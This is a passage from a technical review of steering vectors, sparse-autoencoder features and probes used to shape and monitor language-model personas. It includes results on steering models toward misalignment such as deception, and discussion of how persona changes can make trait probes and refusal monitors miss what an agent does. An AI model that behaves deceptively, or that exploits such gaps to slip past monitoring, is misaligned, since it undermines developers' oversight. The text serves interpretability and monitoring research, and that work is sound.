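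The trained method learned from prompted answers after the researchers had removed those that were incoherent or failed to show the trait. This filtering could explain its advantage over prompting, so the advantage doesn't show that the method captures anything the prompt doesn't. The method worked less well for some formatting instructions, where changing the strength of a single direction per layer could not reproduce the prompt's effect.

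### Which behaviours respond to steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated difference-of-means vectors and added them at layer 15. These are the average trait scores for four of the five categories:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
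| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of character, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely for style and formatting, the remaining category. Steering could produce double spacing but was worse than prompting at writing in capital letters.

Bas and Novak argue that steering can change dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a specific identity requires. A related explanation is that averaging removes this knowledge. A vector averaged from many answers given as Marie Curie keeps what they share, such as a formal tone, but loses the specific fact each one needed. A prompt keeps her name in the context, so the model can use it to retrieve a different fact for each question.

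Their results from varying the steering strength complicate this account. Characters and formatting reached the highest trait scores, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the table. Only public figures did badly in both analyses, so the case for a limit on knowledge is strongest for them.

The trait scores also don't show that steered responses were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting, while coherence averaged 49 and 88. The steering averages may include very strong steering, since Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20. Even so, an agent that expresses a trait while ignoring its task is a poor model of an agent with a persona. The loss of relevance and coherence probably explains why steering matched prompting on misalignment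 here but scored far lower when the two were compared at equal coherence.

Results also varied widely within categories. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting but raised the average for the misalignment category by only 2, so it must have done worse on other behaviours in that category. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not help predict which vectors would work (correlation −0.05).

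### Labels and effects

Steering a feature can also have a strong effect that you wouldn't expect from its label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model said it was an AI without feelings. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained such a disclaimer. Strongly suppressing the feature lowered the share to 3.1%, as expected from its label. But strengthening it also lowered the share, to 34.4% at a coefficient of 500 and zero at 1,000.

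With steering at 500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with first-person philosophical reflections. Many of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Its label also referred to disclaimers, but suppressing it raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and 89% of the answers passed the check. Such changes of voice may be unusual, because a search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case. Qwen's text had often deteriorated at the steering strengths where a change might have appeared.

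The same study shows how to match random directions properly, by choosing ones that change the length and angle of the activations about as much as suppressing the features does. Suppressing three Qwen features together filled recipes and other texts with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. The matched random directions did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and suppressing five other sets of three features never did, so the failure depended on which features were suppressed.

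The random directions still reduced the variety of words by about a third, so comparing a persona vector only with no steering would confuse its specific effects with general damage. Common checks for broken text can miss that damage because they flag very short answers and repeated words but may pass text that repeats whole phrases.

Suppressing any one of the three features at the same coefficient left the recipes intact. A persona could similarly depend on several features or redundant attention heads, and removing only one would then make that one look unimportant.

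### Predicting side effects before steering

Checking every feature at several strengths takes a lot of computation. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which features could be steered with few side effects, using measurements that don't require steering. These include how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them and which tokens it promotes.

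Duan measured the effects of 300 features in each of four models. A feature was stable if it changed the logits similarly across texts. It had low collateral spread if it changed few features in a later layer relative to its effect on the logits.

The measurements predicted a feature's stability and collateral spread better than its frequency or strength did. When Duan used them to choose new features in GPT-2 small, those features were more stable and had less collateral spread. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they had less collateral spread but were not reliably more stable. The most useful measurements differed between models, so researchers would have to refit the predictor for each model.

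A feature can score as stable in the selection test even if it has opposite effects in different games. This is because the test's main measure uses the absolute value of the cosine similarity between each change in the logits and the average change. Suppose a feature raises the logit for giving money by 1 in three games and lowers it by 1 in a fourth. The average change is positive, so the cosine similarities are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, but the mean of their absolute values is 1. The feature therefore gets a perfect score even though it makes the agent less generous in the fourth game.

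Duan also steered only the last token of Wikipedia passages, at a low strength, so the predictions might not extend to an agent steered throughout a long task.

### Trait vectors under another persona

Researchers usually calculate trait vectors while the model acts as the default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, recalculated them using prompts that gave the model other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, in ways that were consistent across traits and personas. These changes corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well probes worked.

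Suppose the vector for assertiveness is (1, 0) for the Assistant and (0.6, 0.8) for a pirate. If the pirate becomes more assertive by 5 units along its own vector, a probe calibrated on the Assistant records an increase of only 3. A developer monitoring agents with that probe would underestimate the change most in the personas furthest from the Assistant.

The new vectors don't necessarily mean that the model has a separate concept of assertiveness for each persona. An assertive pirate and an assertive doctor use different words, and vectors calculated from their answers could reflect that difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar problem when they calculated evil vectors from different kinds of text.

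Some directions seem to carry over between personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. The resulting preference vector tracked the models' choices even when different prompts changed those choices. Personas could therefore share a direction for "I prefer this task" while differing in which tasks they prefer and in how they express assertiveness.

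Persona can also matter after the model has computed the behaviour that a vector measures. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, finds that earlier layers compute a refusal and late layers control whether it reaches the output. The paper also finds that treating refusal as one isolated direction misses its dependence on persona. A monitor reading the earlier layers might detect a refusal that the agent never expresses, so developers would need to test the monitor under each persona they plan to use.

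### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector that works perfectly may not be the only one that does. Suppose an agent's gift depends only on the first of two numbers in its activations. Adding (2, 0) or (2, 5) then changes the gift by the same amount, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.37. A steering vector is identifiable if no vector in another direction has the same effects.

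Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not identifiable in general. For small changes, a matrix J describes how each logit responds to the activation, so adding v changes the logits by about Jv. If v₀ is a direction to which no logit responds, then Jv₀ = 0 and:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any amount of v₀ therefore leaves the output unchanged. The argument is sound for one prompt, but J changes with the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if v₀ never affects the output, and a direction that has no effect in a dictator game might matter when the model writes a poem.

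Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of directions in Llama-3.1-8B have no effect on meaning. They infer this from how activations vary across 200 prompts, without measuring how the output responds, and acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two are linked. If they used one activation per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 199 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would look unused in any model.

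They also tested the claim by steering Llama and Qwen towards five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores. The average standardised difference was 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below the usual threshold for a small effect. But the added vector had a length of 1, which would be a minor change if the steering vector was much longer.

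The logits provide a stricter test because the researchers matched the vectors' lengths. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the original steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was 27% to 53% smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. However, replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another, while adding the perpendicular vector only adds one. If the effects are unrelated and equally large, the ratio of the smaller change to the larger should be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if no vectors are equivalent. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

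These objections weaken the claim that most directions are interchangeable, but not the narrower point that researchers can't identify a direction from behaviour alone. In Yap's experiments, several nearly perpendicular vectors stopped an agent from asking the user questions. Two equally accurate probes also gave vectors with very different effects on tool use.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by measuring and changing activations as well as observing behaviour. In the two-number example, suppose a generous persona prompt moves the activation by (2, 5). Measuring that change rules out (2, 0) as a full description of what the prompt does. Undoing only the change to the second number would leave the gift unchanged, which shows that the prompt affects the gift through the first. There may be other directions that the prompt doesn't change and the gift doesn't depend on, but they play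 no part in the persona's effect.
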